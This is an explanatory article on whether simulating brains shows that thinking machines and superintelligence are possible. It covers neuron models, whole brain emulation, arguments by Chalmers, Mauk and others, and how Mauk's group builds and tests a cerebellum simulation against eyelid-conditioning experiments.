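# Does simulating the brain show that machine minds and superintelligence are possible?

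## What does it mean to simulate a brain?

A brain simulation is a computer model that calculates how the activity of neurons, or of whole brain regions, changes over time. Neuroscientists build these models mainly to test ideas about how brains work. They also come up in arguments about whether a machine could think, since a computer that did everything a brain does would seem to be a good candidate for a thinking machine.

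Neuroscientists disagree about whether a computer could simulate a brain. For *Think Tank* (2018), the editor David Linden asked leading brain researchers which idea about brain function they would most like to explain to the world. Miguel Nicolelis (2018) called his essay *The Human Brain, the True Creator of Everything, Cannot Be Simulated by Any Turing Machine*. The next essay, by Michael Mauk, is titled *There Is No Principle That Prevents Us from Eventually Building Machines That Think*. A Turing machine is the mathematical model of what any digital computer can compute, given enough time and memory, so Nicolelis is ruling out today's computers and any faster ones of the same kind. He and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel defend the same position in a book, using mathematical, neurobiological and evolutionary arguments. Mauk disagrees, arguing that brains are physical systems whose parts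 scientists can measure and simulate.

Taken at their word, the two titles are compatible. A machine that thinks need not be a digital computer, and it need not simulate a human brain. It therefore helps to separate four claims that people often run together:

1. A machine mind (an artificial system that thinks) is possible.
2. Engineers could build a machine mind by copying a brain.
3. Brain simulation is a likely route to general intelligence, which is the ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of task at about human level.
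4. Machines could far exceed human ability, to the point of superintelligence, which is intelligence that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every field.

A copy of a human brain that could think would show that machine minds are possible. Failing to make one would show very little, because engineers might build a thinking machine on some other plan. Even if copying is possible, other methods might reach general intelligence sooner or more cheaply. An exact copy of an average person's brain would have average abilities, so it would not by itself be superintelligent. General intelligence and superintelligence both require breadth, so a program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else has neither. Whether a thinking machine must also be conscious is a separate question, and none of these claims depends on the answer.

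### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that receives most of its inputs on a tree of fine branches called dendrites and sends its output along a fibre called the axon, which can split and reach many other cells. Inputs raise or lower a small voltage across the cell's outer membrane. If the voltage rises past a critical value, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond. A neuron's spikes all have roughly the same shape. Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues conclude in the textbook *Neuronal Dynamics* that the shape cannot carry information, so a modeller can treat each spike as an event at a single moment.

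A synapse is a junction through which one neuron influences another. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which moves the receiving cell's voltage a little closer to its threshold (excitation) or further away (inhibition). The size of this effect is the synapse's strength, which activity can change. Lasting changes of this kind, in synapses or neurons, are called plasticity and are the basis of learning. Plasticity includes the growth of new connections and the loss of old ones, so a model with fixed wiring leaves out part of how a brain learns even if its synapse strengths can change.

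A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons in all or part of a nervous system. Researchers have complete connectomes for the worm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. The fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons and the human brain about 86 billion, according to the Allen Institute's *How Far Are We from Human Brain Simulation* (2026).

A connectome maps a brain's wiring but doesn't model its activity. Nearly all existing connectomes come from electron microscopy of dead tissue. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), these images contain little information about the tissue's chemistry, such as which neurotransmitter a synapse uses or which receptors and ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through the membrane) a cell has. Those features determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires. Even with a perfect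 wiring map, a modeller has to get these values from recordings of living brains or estimate them.

### How much detail to include

Models of the nervous system range from single molecules to whole regions, and every level omits something. At the finest levels, researchers model an ion channel or the chemistry inside one cell and leave out almost all of the network. Models at the next level include a cell and the space around it. *1st INCF Workshop on Large-scale Modeling of the Nervous System*, Djurfeldt and Lansner's report on a 2006 meeting, describes early work of this type by Gabriel Wittum. He treated the tissue as a continuous volume and solved equations for the electric field throughout it. In his simulations, two branches of the same cell affected each other directly through the field, with no synapse between them. Standard neuron models do not include this effect. This method takes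 more computing time, and Wittum's attempts covered a single cell.

More commonly, modellers who care about a neuron's shape divide its branches into short electrical segments, or compartments, and calculate a voltage for each. Within a compartment, they typically track the currents through different types of ion channel, using equations like those Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the giant nerve fibre of the squid. A complex dendritic tree can need more than 1,000 compartments, according to *Modeling Single-Neuron Dynamics and Computations*, a review by Herz, Gollisch and colleagues (2006). In one success the review describes, simulations of Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, predicted that the synaptic input behind certain spike patterns in the living animal was inhibitory on balance, and later experiments supported this. These models leave out most of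 the cell's internal chemistry and the fluid around it. They also take a lot of computing power to run, and they have so many interacting variables that Herz and colleagues think a mathematical understanding of their behaviour is out of reach.

A point neuron has no branches, just one voltage for the whole cell. In the simplest version, the integrate-and-fire neuron, the cell sums its inputs and spikes when the voltage reaches a threshold. This version also omits the ion channels and the shape of the spike. The idea goes back about a century, to the French physiologist Louis Lapicque.

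The literature is not fully consistent on how much that matters. Herz and colleagues call the integrate-and-fire model far from accurate for real neurons. *The Scientific Case for Brain Simulations* (Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues, 2019) reports that point neurons are excellent at reproducing the spikes recorded from real cells when an experimenter injects a current. The two findings concern different things.

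Injecting a current tests how a cell turns input into spikes, but probably reveals little about how its branches combine inputs that arrive at different places. The versions that match recordings well also tend to be extended with an extra variable or a smoother threshold, as Djurfeldt and Lansner describe.

At the coarse end, one unit stands for a whole population of neurons or a brain region, and the model calculates only its average firing rate. It leaves out individual spikes, so it loses any information that depends on which cell fired or exactly when. Physicists do something similar when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure and ignore the molecules. Einevoll and colleagues make this comparison but caution that a change in one DNA molecule can alter a brain drastically, as in Huntington's disease, whereas swapping one gas molecule for another changes nothing.

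Djurfeldt and Lansner consider a model realistic if data at its own level constrain its parameters and if it correctly predicts data that nobody used to tune it. They therefore reject ranking these models' realism by how detailed they are. A detailed model has more parameters to set, and if modellers adjust them until the model behaves properly, they cannot count that behaviour as a prediction.

### One neuron, one millisecond at a time

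The integrate-and-fire neuron is simple enough to work through by hand. In the section *Integrate-And-Fire Models* of their textbook, Gerstner and colleagues treat the membrane as an electrical component that stores charge and slowly leaks it. This gives the equation

τ × dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R × I

Here V is the voltage, V_rest its resting value, I the input current and R the membrane's resistance. The time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage responds. The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest, and the second is the effect of the input current. If the neuron could not spike, a constant input would make its voltage settle at R × I above rest.

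A simulated neuron might have a resting voltage of −70 millivolts (mV), a threshold of −50 mV and a time constant of 20 milliseconds (ms), and receive a constant input that would eventually raise its voltage by 25 mV, to −45 mV. A computer can solve the equation in small steps using the Euler method, which Neuromatch teaches in its online course. At each 1 ms step, it adds one twentieth of the difference between the present voltage and −45 mV. Starting from rest, the first step adds 25/20 = 1.25 mV. The next adds slightly less, because the leak has begun to pull the voltage back toward rest.

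| Time (ms) | Voltage (mV) | Added in the next step (mV) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −70.00 | 1.25 |
| 1 | −68.75 | 1.19 |
| 2 | −67.56 | 1.13 |
| 10 | −59.97 | 0.75 |
| 20 | −53.96 | 0.45 |
| 31 | −50.10 | 0.25 |
| 32 | −49.84 | spike, then reset |

In the exact solution of the equation, the voltage crosses the threshold at 20 × ln(25/5), or about 32.2 ms, so the 1 ms steps introduce only a small error. After the spike, the program resets the voltage, here to −70 mV, and the voltage starts to climb again. Many models add a short pause during which the neuron cannot fire. *Integrate and Fire*, a text from New York University, uses a pause of 4 ms, which would make this neuron spike about 28 times a second.

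A weaker input, enough to raise the voltage by 15 mV, would never make the neuron spike, because the voltage would level off at −55 mV. An input strong enough to raise the voltage by 40 mV would cause the first spike after about 14 ms.

In a network, most of a neuron's input comes from other neurons. Suppose that each arriving spike raises the voltage by 0.5 mV, and that this increase decays with the same 20 ms time constant. Forty spikes arriving together would bring a resting neuron to its threshold, but the same forty spread evenly over 100 ms would raise its voltage by only about 4 mV, so timing matters even in this very simple model.

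To simulate the network, the computer repeats one routine for every cell at every step:

- It adds up the effects of the spikes that have just arrived, each weighted by the strength of its synapse.
- It applies the leak and calculates the new voltage.
- If the voltage has reached the threshold, it records a spike, resets the cell and schedules the spike's arrival at every neuron downstream.
- If the model includes plasticity, it updates the synapse strengths.

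At 1 ms per step, simulating one second of activity takes 1,000 rounds of this routine. The amount of computation grows with the number of neurons and synapses, which is why simulating a human brain takes so much hardware. The routine contains no instructions for seeing or remembering, so if the network does either, the ability has to come from the wiring, the synapse strengths and the input.

Einevoll and colleagues use "model" for the set of equations with all its parameters, "simulator" for the software that runs the model, and "simulation" for a single run. Running the same model on two simulators is a useful check, because a result that appears on only one may be caused by the software.

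### Simulations, emulations and trained networks

A simulation in this broad sense can be useful even if it reproduces only a few chosen measurements. Einevoll and colleagues compare brain simulation to weather forecasting, which predicts temperature, rain and wind. They want brain models to predict spikes and the signals that electrodes record inside the brain or on the scalp. A model could match all of these measurements for one patch of cortex without reproducing any of the animal's behavior.

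Whole brain emulation sets a much higher standard. It requires simulating a complete brain faithfully enough to reproduce what that brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe the basic idea as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. They require an emulation to reproduce both the brain's behaviour and, at some suitable level of description, the internal causes of that behaviour. The emulation only has to stay within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise, rather than match it spike for spike. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so tiny differences grow, and even two runs of a perfect emulation could diverge.

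They also argue that engineers could build an emulation without understanding how the brain as a whole works. The engineers would need the low-level facts about the brain's parts and the rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. If this is right, it would be possible to copy a brain without explaining intelligence. The hard part is deciding which facts are relevant, which Zanichelli and colleagues regard as an open empirical question. They list hormones, non-neuronal cells and the diffusion of signalling molecules among the things that might be necessary.

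The artificial neural networks used in AI differ from brain simulations. Their units loosely resemble point neurons. Each unit typically adds up weighted inputs and passes the sum through a fixed function, usually with no spikes and no voltage that changes over time. Training adjusts the weights to improve performance on a task, such as predicting the next word of a text, so setting them doesn't require measuring a brain.

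Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, told the Allen Institute that large language models are in a sense brain simulators, because they replicate some aspects of human behaviour with a different architecture. This use of "simulation" can mislead, because it refers only to a match in outputs, which is narrower than the usual meaning in computational neuroscience. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the brain that produced it.

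A brain simulation has to match data from a nervous system, while a network trained on a task has to do the task well, by whatever internal means. An exact emulation of a fruit fly's brain would have only a fly's abilities, but a trained network can do arithmetic or translate French without being wired like any brain. The fitting method does not distinguish the two kinds of model, because neuroscientists now also use training techniques from AI to fit brain simulations to recordings.

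*Correction to the paragraph on point neurons: the sentence beginning "I think both can be right" contains a drafting slip and should read "The two findings concern different things."*

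## Why does Michael Mauk think a thinking machine is possible?

Michael Mauk is a neuroscientist at the University of Texas at Austin. He studies the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps time and coordinate movement, and builds computer simulations of it. His essay is the last one before the epilogue in *Think Tank*, which came out in 2018. In December of that year, he also gave a public talk, which UT Austin lists as *The Artificial Brain: A Conversation about Brains, Computers, and Artificial Minds*.

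The essay is behind a paywall and reviewers of the book have mostly not discussed it, so the argument below is a reconstruction from Mauk's title and his scientific work. He may put it differently.

1. A brain consists of cells that obey the laws of physics and chemistry.
2. Scientists can measure what those cells do and write it down as rules.
3. A machine that follows the same rules, with the same connections, will do what the cells do.
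4. Nothing known about brains suggests that this stops working somewhere between a small circuit and a whole brain.

If all four are right, people could eventually build a machine that thinks. Someone who has simulated a brain region has first-hand experience of measuring cells and turning the measurements into rules. But going from one region to a whole brain is an extrapolation, and the cerebellum may make it look easier than it is. Its circuit is unusually regular, with the same small pattern repeated many times, so methods that work there may not work in regions with less regular wiring.

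The claim in the title is more modest than it may sound. A principle here is something like a law of nature or a mathematical theorem. A person could agree that no such principle prevents us from building a thinking machine and still expect it to take a thousand years.

### The brain as an existence proof

An existence proof is an argument that something is possible because an example of it already exists. Birds showed that objects heavier than air could fly long before anyone built an aeroplane. Likewise, if the human brain does our thinking, then a physical object weighing less than two kilograms can think.

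How much this proves depends on what counts as a machine. If a machine is any system of parts that obey physical laws, the brain is already a thinking machine and the question is settled. The interesting claim is that people could build one. Suppose a laboratory could assemble a brain atom by atom, identical to one that had grown naturally. The two would differ only in their history, so it is hard to see why the grown brain would think and the assembled one would not. The assembled brain would then be an artificial system that thinks, though it would be made of living cells.

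A thinking machine made of silicon also requires the assumption of substrate independence, the claim that a mind depends on how its parts are organised and not on what they are made of. A thinking program on an ordinary computer requires the additional assumption that a Turing machine can reproduce whatever the brain's parts do that matters for thought. Nicolelis denies this, and the existence of brains doesn't show whether it is true.

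Robert Marks, an engineer and the author of *Non-Computable You*, thinks a principle does rule out a thinking machine. IEEE SMC's *Robert Marks* (2026) compares the limits of computers to the impossibility of trisecting an angle with a compass and straightedge or building a perpetual motion machine. Marks concludes that AI will never have emotions, creativity or understanding.

His examples are good illustrations of real barriers. Mathematicians have proved that no compass-and-straightedge method can trisect every angle, and a perpetual motion machine would violate the conservation of energy. But nobody has found a working perpetual motion machine, while billions of working brains exist. Any principle that rules out thinking machines has to allow thinking brains, so it must rest on some difference between the two. Marks looks for that difference in aspects of the mind that no computer can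 calculate and that may lie beyond the brain's biology. Others might look for it in the chemistry of living cells.

The proof that an arbitrary angle can't be trisected applies only to constructions with a compass and an unmarked straightedge. With two marks on the straightedge, trisection is easy. Similarly, a proof that no Turing machine can do what a brain does wouldn't rule out thinking machines, because a thinking machine need not be a digital computer.

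### Chalmers's emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out a more explicit argument that starts from the brain. His paper is about an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965: that machines more intelligent than people could design still better machines. To get that process going, Chalmers first needs a machine at about human level. He argues for one as follows:

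1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate it.
3. If they emulate it, there will be artificial intelligence.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be artificial intelligence before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Prinz (2013), a commentary on the paper, gives natural disasters and a lack of motivation as examples.

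**The brain is a machine.** Chalmers means that it is a complex system of parts that interact according to laws, like a heart or a kidney. This is a well-supported empirical claim. A neuron whose voltage kept changing with no physical cause, for example, would be evidence against it, but physiologists have recorded from neurons for many decades and have no accepted case of this.

Someone who believes in a non-physical mind can say either that it influences the brain or that it doesn't. If it does, some neurons must respond to something outside known physics, and experiments could in principle detect this. If it doesn't, the brain is still a machine, and an accurate copy would talk and act just as the original does, even when talking about its own mind.

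**People will be able to emulate the brain.** Most of the difficulty is in this claim, because it combines three others. A computer must be able to calculate what the brain's parts do accurately enough, scientists must be able to get the necessary measurements from a real brain, and someone must have enough computing power to run the emulation. The first is partly a question of mathematics and physics, and the other two are forecasts about technology.

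In his introduction to the interview *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel*, Danaylov (2015) remarked that people often presume that if the brain is a machine, a computer can copy it, and that this presumption has had very little scientific scrutiny. Chalmers does give reasons for it. He thinks that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as one likes, and that science keeps getting better at simulating biological systems.

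The point about microscopic physics supports the claim that a thinking machine is possible much better than the claim that one will exist "before long". Simulating a brain atom by atom would take far too much computation to be practical. A practical simulation depends on a coarser description being good enough, perhaps at the level of cells and synapses, and nobody yet knows what level of detail is needed.

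In *The Singularity is Far*, David Linden (2011), who later edited *Think Tank*, questioned the timing of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that by the late 2030s people would routinely scan a brain and upload its contents to a computer. Linden agreed with Kurzweil that the mind resides entirely in the nervous system, with no soul or other non-biological ingredient, but objected that Kurzweil had confused data with insight. In Linden's view, understanding was growing only linearly while biological data grew exponentially. When scientists finished sequencing the human genome, nobody could look at it and see how a fertilised egg becomes a baby. A map of where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain was a wonderful tool, he wrote, but it had led to few sudden breakthroughs.

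Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation doesn't require understanding the whole brain, which answers part of this. But engineers would still need the rules for its parts, such as how a given synapse changes with use, and finding those rules takes the kind of slow experimental work Linden had in mind.

**An emulation would be intelligent.** This is close to true by definition, because Chalmers judges intelligence by behaviour, and an emulation would behave as intelligently as the brain it copied. Experiments would add little, except about the inputs an emulation needs. An uploaded brain would need the inputs it always had, according to the article behind Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist*, so engineers would also have to simulate its senses and its ability to move. Without these, even a perfect copy might not behave like a person.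 Many philosophers would dispute that a machine thinks just because it behaves as if it does, but that is a disagreement about what thinking is.

Chalmers concludes that there will be artificial intelligence, "absent defeaters." This qualification doesn't make the conclusion empty, because a defeater must be something that stops people from using a capacity they have. A war that destroyed every laboratory would be a defeater. If people discovered that no method can scan a brain in enough detail, the argument would fail, because they would lack the capacity to emulate a brain. High cost could count either way. If no economy could ever afford an emulation, people would lack the capacity, but if governments could afford one and preferred to spend the money on something else, the defeater would be a lack of motivation.

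Chalmers claims considerably more than Mauk's title does, because he predicts that artificial intelligence will arrive and roughly when. If brains proved too hard to scan, for instance, his argument could fail while Mauk's claim remained true. Chalmers has a second argument for the same conclusion that doesn't depend on scanning. Evolution produced human intelligence without planning, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. He needs methods other than emulation for the later step to superintelligence, since, as The New Atlantis reports, he doesn't think emulation can be extended to produce ever greater intelligence.

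### What "no principle" leaves open

People who agree that thinking machines are possible disagree widely about when to expect them. In *On the Eve of Artificial Minds*, the theoretical neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith proposes a timeline covering fifty years. A researcher in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How could a human mind be put on a computer?* expects computers that consider themselves conscious, much as people do, within a couple of decades. Chalmers (2012), replying to 26 commentaries on his paper, still gave a timescale of centuries for superintelligent systems. These forecasts differ partly because they concern different achievements, but all are compatible with the view that thinking machines will eventually be built.

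Practical difficulty is a separate matter, as Linden's discussion of brain scanning illustrates. Kurzweil had proposed sending tiny robots through the brain to record its activity. At seven microns across, each robot would be about half as wide as the body of a typical neuron. Brain tissue has almost no free space, and molecular cables that carry signals run through the narrow gaps between its cells. The robot would also need to carry its own power source, escape the immune cells that attack foreign bodies, and avoid disturbing the activity it was there to measure. Linden called these problems enormous but did not think any of them was fundamentally or philosophically unsolvable, so his pessimism about the 2030s is consistent with Mauk's title.

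The method for building a thinking machine is also open. *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) traces the foundations of AI to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described each neuron as a logic device that is either on or off. They were trying to explain the nervous system. The field that grew from their work kept the simplified neuron and left out most of the brain's variety of cells and connections. If a machine of this kind came to think, Mauk's title would be correct, even though brain simulation would have contributed very little.

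A machine could perhaps think without being conscious. In Scientific American's *Will Machines Ever Become Conscious?*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch suggests that AI may equal human intelligence without having experiences like ours. Michael Tye, a philosopher at Mauk's university, has written a paper on how anyone could tell whether a machine is conscious, which he discussed with Life & Letters (2026). If "think" in Mauk's title means solving problems and reasoning, his claim doesn't depend on whether the machine is conscious. The claim is much harder to defend if "think" means having an inner life, because it isn't obvious that measuring cells would show what a copy of them would feel.

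### Is a lack of known obstacles good evidence?

A critic could object that Mauk is arguing from ignorance. There could be an obstacle he doesn't know about, and many projects have seemed feasible until someone tried them.

Whether the complaint is fair depends on how likely researchers were to have found a barrier by now if one existed. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a barrier exists. If researchers would have had a 60% chance of discovering a real barrier by now, their failure to find one should lower that probability to about 29%. If they would have had only a 10% chance, it should fall only to about 47%. The figures are invented, but they show why failing to find a barrier can be much stronger evidence against one in some fields than in others.

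The lack of an accepted mathematical barrier to machine thought is some evidence that there isn't one. William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, argues in *Will AI Succeed?* that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable. Such proofs exist for other problems. Mathematicians have long accepted, for example, that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, which is known as the halting problem. Philosophers and mathematicians have offered similar arguments about the mind since at least the 1960s, but none has won general acceptance. Rapaport concludes that there is no logical reason to think AI won't eventually match human intelligence.

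That conclusion is reasonable, though people who accept one of the disputed arguments will disagree. It also covers only one kind of obstacle, because a computable process can still require measurements that nobody can take or more computing power than anyone has.

Practical obstacles tend to appear when people attempt a project. Nobody has tried to scan a whole human brain in enough detail to emulate it, so there has been little chance to discover what would go wrong. The absence of known obstacles is therefore weak evidence that emulating a human brain is feasible. Mauk's claim that a thinking machine is possible in principle is better supported, because the existence of the brain is also evidence for it.

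### Can anyone test the claim?

One working machine would prove that a thinking machine is possible, but no number of failures could prove that it is impossible, because the next attempt might use a better method. The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that the same is true of any bare claim that something exists. He would not have counted such claims as scientific on their own, because no observation can contradict them.

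A single thinking machine would refute the opposite claim, that no machine can ever think, so the sceptics' position is more testable by Popper's standard.

Failed attempts to simulate a brain prove little about whether it can be done. Amazing Stories' sceptical article *Are Conscious Computers Impossible* (2019) describes a large European project that began in 2013 as now largely understood to have failed, and adds that it had turned from simulating a brain towards software tools for studying brain data. This is evidence about what one plan and budget could achieve in that decade. It would count heavily against the possibility of brain simulation only if there had been good reason to expect success by then, supposing that simulation is possible.

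Proof by example settles the question only for people who have agreed beforehand on what would count as thought. In BrainFacts' *Will We Ever Understand the Mind*, the writer responds to a critic called Brooks, who had claimed that certain human behaviour was beyond the reach of neuroscience, by imagining a robot programmed to behave in just those ways. If the robot worked, it would show that people can build humanlike behaviour by purely mechanical means. A sceptic could accept that and still deny that the robot was thinking.

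Narrower claims, such as "this model reproduces the activity of this circuit", are much easier to test, and they often turn out to be false. In *Theoretical neuroscience rising*, Abbott (2008) describes the theorist's job as developing and testing ideas, frequently rejecting them and only sometimes promoting them. Mauk's model of the cerebellum is similarly testable, because researchers can compare what it learns with what an animal learns.

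Such a test works only if the modeller says which measurements the model should match. Inference recounts a dispute that shows what can happen otherwise. Dharmendra Modha of IBM claimed to have reverse-engineered a cat's entire cortex, using a supercomputer with 147,456 processors. Henry Markram, who led a rival effort, objected that the simulation was not biologically realistic, although his own work also simplified real neurons. Both men could agree on what the computer had calculated and still disagree about whether it had simulated a cat's cortex.

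Each time a model reproduces a circuit's behaviour on measurements nobody used to tune it, it becomes a little more likely that people will one day be able to emulate a whole brain. Failures are harder to interpret because modellers can usually blame missing data, and they are often right, since scientists have measured so little of most circuits. Mauk should worry if scientists thoroughly measured a circuit's cells and connections, and no model built from those measurements could reproduce its behaviour.

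## How is a simulation of one brain region built and tested?

Mauk's group tests its simulation of the cerebellum with eyelid conditioning, a simple form of learning in which the cerebellum is central. An experimenter plays a tone and, a fraction of a second later, makes the animal blink, for example with a puff of air or a few electrical pulses beside the eye. After many repetitions, the animal starts to close its eye during the tone, in time for the puff. If the experimenter then plays the tone alone, the animal gradually stops responding.

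The task suits modellers because its input and output are easy to measure. *Feedback inhibition underlies new computational functions of cerebellar interneurons* (2022) describes rabbit experiments by Halverson, Kim, Mauk and colleagues. Each session had 108 trials about 30 seconds apart, and the pulses came 250, 500, 700 or 750 ms after the tone began. An infrared sensor tracked the eyelid, which moved 6 mm when it closed fully, and the group counted a movement of at least 0.3 mm as a learned response. Electrically stimulating the fibres that carry the tone signal into the cerebellum works as well as the tone itself as a cue, according to *Cerebellar implementation of movement sequences through feedback* (2018).

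### The circuit and its learning rule

Signals about the tone enter the cerebellum along mossy fibres. These excite granule cells, which are tiny and extremely numerous, and the granule cells excite Purkinje cells. Purkinje cells provide the only output of the cerebellar cortex, the outer layer of the cerebellum. They inhibit the deep cerebellar nuclei, clusters of cells that drive the eyelid muscles through other centres in the brainstem. Since Purkinje cells fire continuously, at up to 100 spikes a second, they normally suppress the deep nuclei. When the Purkinje cells that control the eyelid slow down, the deep nuclei become active and the eye closes.

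The signal from the puff or pulse takes a different path. It activates the inferior olive, a brainstem structure whose axons, called climbing fibres, connect directly to the Purkinje cells. In the standard theory, climbing fibres carry an error signal, which indicates that something has just hit the eye and the animal should have closed it sooner.

A steady tone sounds the same at 100 ms as at 400 ms, so the circuit needs a way to tell the two moments apart. In many models, the granule cells provide it. They excite Golgi cells, which inhibit them in return, and this makes different granule cells fire at different times. In the model from *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* (Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki, 2020), the set of active granule cells changed gradually under a constant input, so each moment had its own set.

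In Mauk's model, the main learning rule applies to each synapse between a granule cell and a Purkinje cell:

1. The synapse changes only when the granule cell fires a strong enough burst of spikes.
2. If a climbing fibre activates the Purkinje cell between 100 and 300 ms after the burst, the synapse weakens.
3. If not, the synapse gets stronger.

Suppose the pulses arrive 500 ms after the tone begins. A granule cell's synapses weaken if it fires a burst between 200 and 400 ms and strengthen if it fires at other times. Over many trials, the Purkinje cell loses excitation in the period just before the pulses. Its firing drops, the deep nuclei become active, and the eye starts to close. The timing depends on which synapses have weakened, not on a number stored somewhere in the circuit.

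When the experimenter plays the tone alone, there are no pulses to trigger the climbing fibres, so most bursts strengthen their synapses and the response fades. The rule may also explain why very short intervals are hard to learn. If the pulses come 150 ms after the tone begins, only bursts in the tone's first 50 ms can weaken a synapse.

A second rule changes the synapses from mossy fibres onto the deep nuclei, depending on whether the Purkinje cells are pausing or firing strongly.

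### What goes into the model

The version that Halverson and colleagues used represents a narrow strip of the cerebellum that controls the eyelid.

| Part | Number in the model | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mossy fibres | 600 | Carry the tone signal |
| Granule cells | 12,000 | Excite Purkinje and Golgi cells |
| Golgi cells | 900 | Inhibit granule cells |
| Stellate cells | 240 | Inhibit Purkinje cells |
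| Basket cells | 96 | Inhibit Purkinje cells |
| Purkinje cells | 24 | Inhibit the deep nuclei |
| Deep nucleus cells | 8 | Produce the output |
| Climbing fibres | 4 | Carry the signal from the eyelid |

The strip has cell types in roughly the same proportions as a real cerebellum, but it is tiny. It has 12,000 synapses from granule cells to Purkinje cells, an average of 500 per Purkinje cell, compared with more than 100,000 for a real Purkinje cell.

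Each cell is a point neuron, updated in steps of 1 ms. It works much like the integrate-and-fire neuron worked through earlier, except that incoming spikes open conductances in the membrane instead of adding a fixed voltage, and the threshold rises after every spike, then gradually falls back.

The program generates the wiring instead of copying it from a particular animal. It lays the cells out on a two-dimensional grid and sets, for each type of connection, the area in which a cell's partners can lie. For example, granule cell axons run across the cerebellum in straight lines, so their area is a long, narrow rectangle. Within the area, the program picks partners at random, subject to known totals such as four mossy fibre inputs per granule cell. This works only if the exact wiring doesn't matter much, which is plausible for a circuit this regular.

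The connection areas and totals come from published anatomy, and the time constants of the synapses come from experiments on brain tissue in a dish. The group tuned the cells' spike thresholds until each type fired as it does in a living animal. To simulate the tone, they made 3% of the mossy fibres fire a short burst at its start and another 3% fire at 80 to 100 spikes a second throughout, basing these patterns on recordings from animals. The model has no eyelid, so its "response" is the smoothed average activity of the eight deep nucleus cells.

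Mauk's group has also spent many years improving the model so that it reproduces what animals do in this task. Its learning to blink on time is therefore weak evidence by Djurfeldt and Lansner's standard, under which a model must correctly predict data that nobody used to tune it. Effects that the group did not design the model to produce would be better evidence.

### All-or-nothing responses

One such effect appears when an animal that has learned to respond to a tone receives an ambiguous version of the input. Khilkevich, Canton-Josh and colleagues (2018), in *A cerebellar adaptation to uncertain inputs*, found that the cerebellum then produces the learned movement less often, but still at its full size.

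Averaged data can hide how an animal responds on individual trials. If a full response closes the eyelid by 5 mm, an animal that closes it halfway on every trial and an animal that closes it fully on half the trials both average 2.5 mm. A model could match that average and still be wrong about how the circuit works, so it should also be tested against individual trials.

Mauk thinks the all-or-nothing strategy is useful because half of a learned movement is usually the wrong movement. For example, someone walking in dim light should either take a step or stay put. Mauk had seen the first hints of the effect about 15 years earlier, according to *Could a Digital Version of this Part of the Brain Be Coming* (Airhart, 2018), an article from his university. His team ran follow-up experiments and then recreated the behaviour in the simulation.

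The experiments came before the simulation, so the result was not a prediction, but it does show that a circuit like the modelled one can produce all-or-nothing responses, which was not obvious beforehand. In the 2022 version of the model, some axons carry a copy of the deep nuclei's output back to the cortex as mossy fibre input. This feedback might explain the all-or-nothing responses, because a response that has started could amplify itself to full size.

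### Predicting what interneurons do

The 2022 study came closer to a real prediction. It began with a connection from Purkinje cells to interneurons, which earlier versions of the model had left out. Interneurons are local inhibitory cells that include the stellate and basket cells. Halverson and colleagues recorded from them in mice whose Purkinje cells fire in response to blue light. In slices of cerebellum, activating the Purkinje cells inhibited 16% of the 371 interneurons tested in the inner third of their layer and none of the 35 tested further out.

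These interneurons inhibit other Purkinje cells in turn. When one Purkinje cell slows down, the interneurons it normally restrains become more active and slow its neighbours too. The group added this feedback to the model by letting Purkinje cells inhibit nine of the 96 basket cells. After training, the model produced three predictions:

- A small group of interneurons should closely track the eyelid response, and the rest should not. The average correlations in the model were 0.60 and −0.02. Without the feedback, no such group appeared.
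- The interneurons in the small group should become more active during the response, as the Purkinje cells slow down.
- The Purkinje cells should slow down before these interneurons speed up.

The group then compared the predictions with recordings from 814 interneurons in ten rabbits. Most interneurons' activity had little or no correlation with eyelid movement, but the spread of correlations fitted two overlapping groups, with averages of 0.43 and −0.05. The researchers treated the 71 interneurons with correlations of at least 0.43 as the ones that receive feedback. In most of the 136 recordings that paired one of these interneurons with a simultaneously recorded Purkinje cell, the Purkinje cell's activity changed first.

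These results support the model, but the second prediction was hardly a separate test. Electrodes in a living rabbit could not directly show which interneurons receive feedback, so the researchers picked those interneurons by how well their activity matched the eyelid's position. Interneurons chosen this way will almost inevitably be more active when the eye closes.

The order of events is better evidence, because selecting interneurons by their correlation with the eyelid does not determine whether they change before or after the Purkinje cells. Direct evidence of the connection in living rabbits was less consistent. Pauses in a Purkinje cell's firing clearly raised the interneuron's activity in 11 of 27 pairs, and bursts lowered it in 13 of 27. Some of the other pairs may not have been connected.

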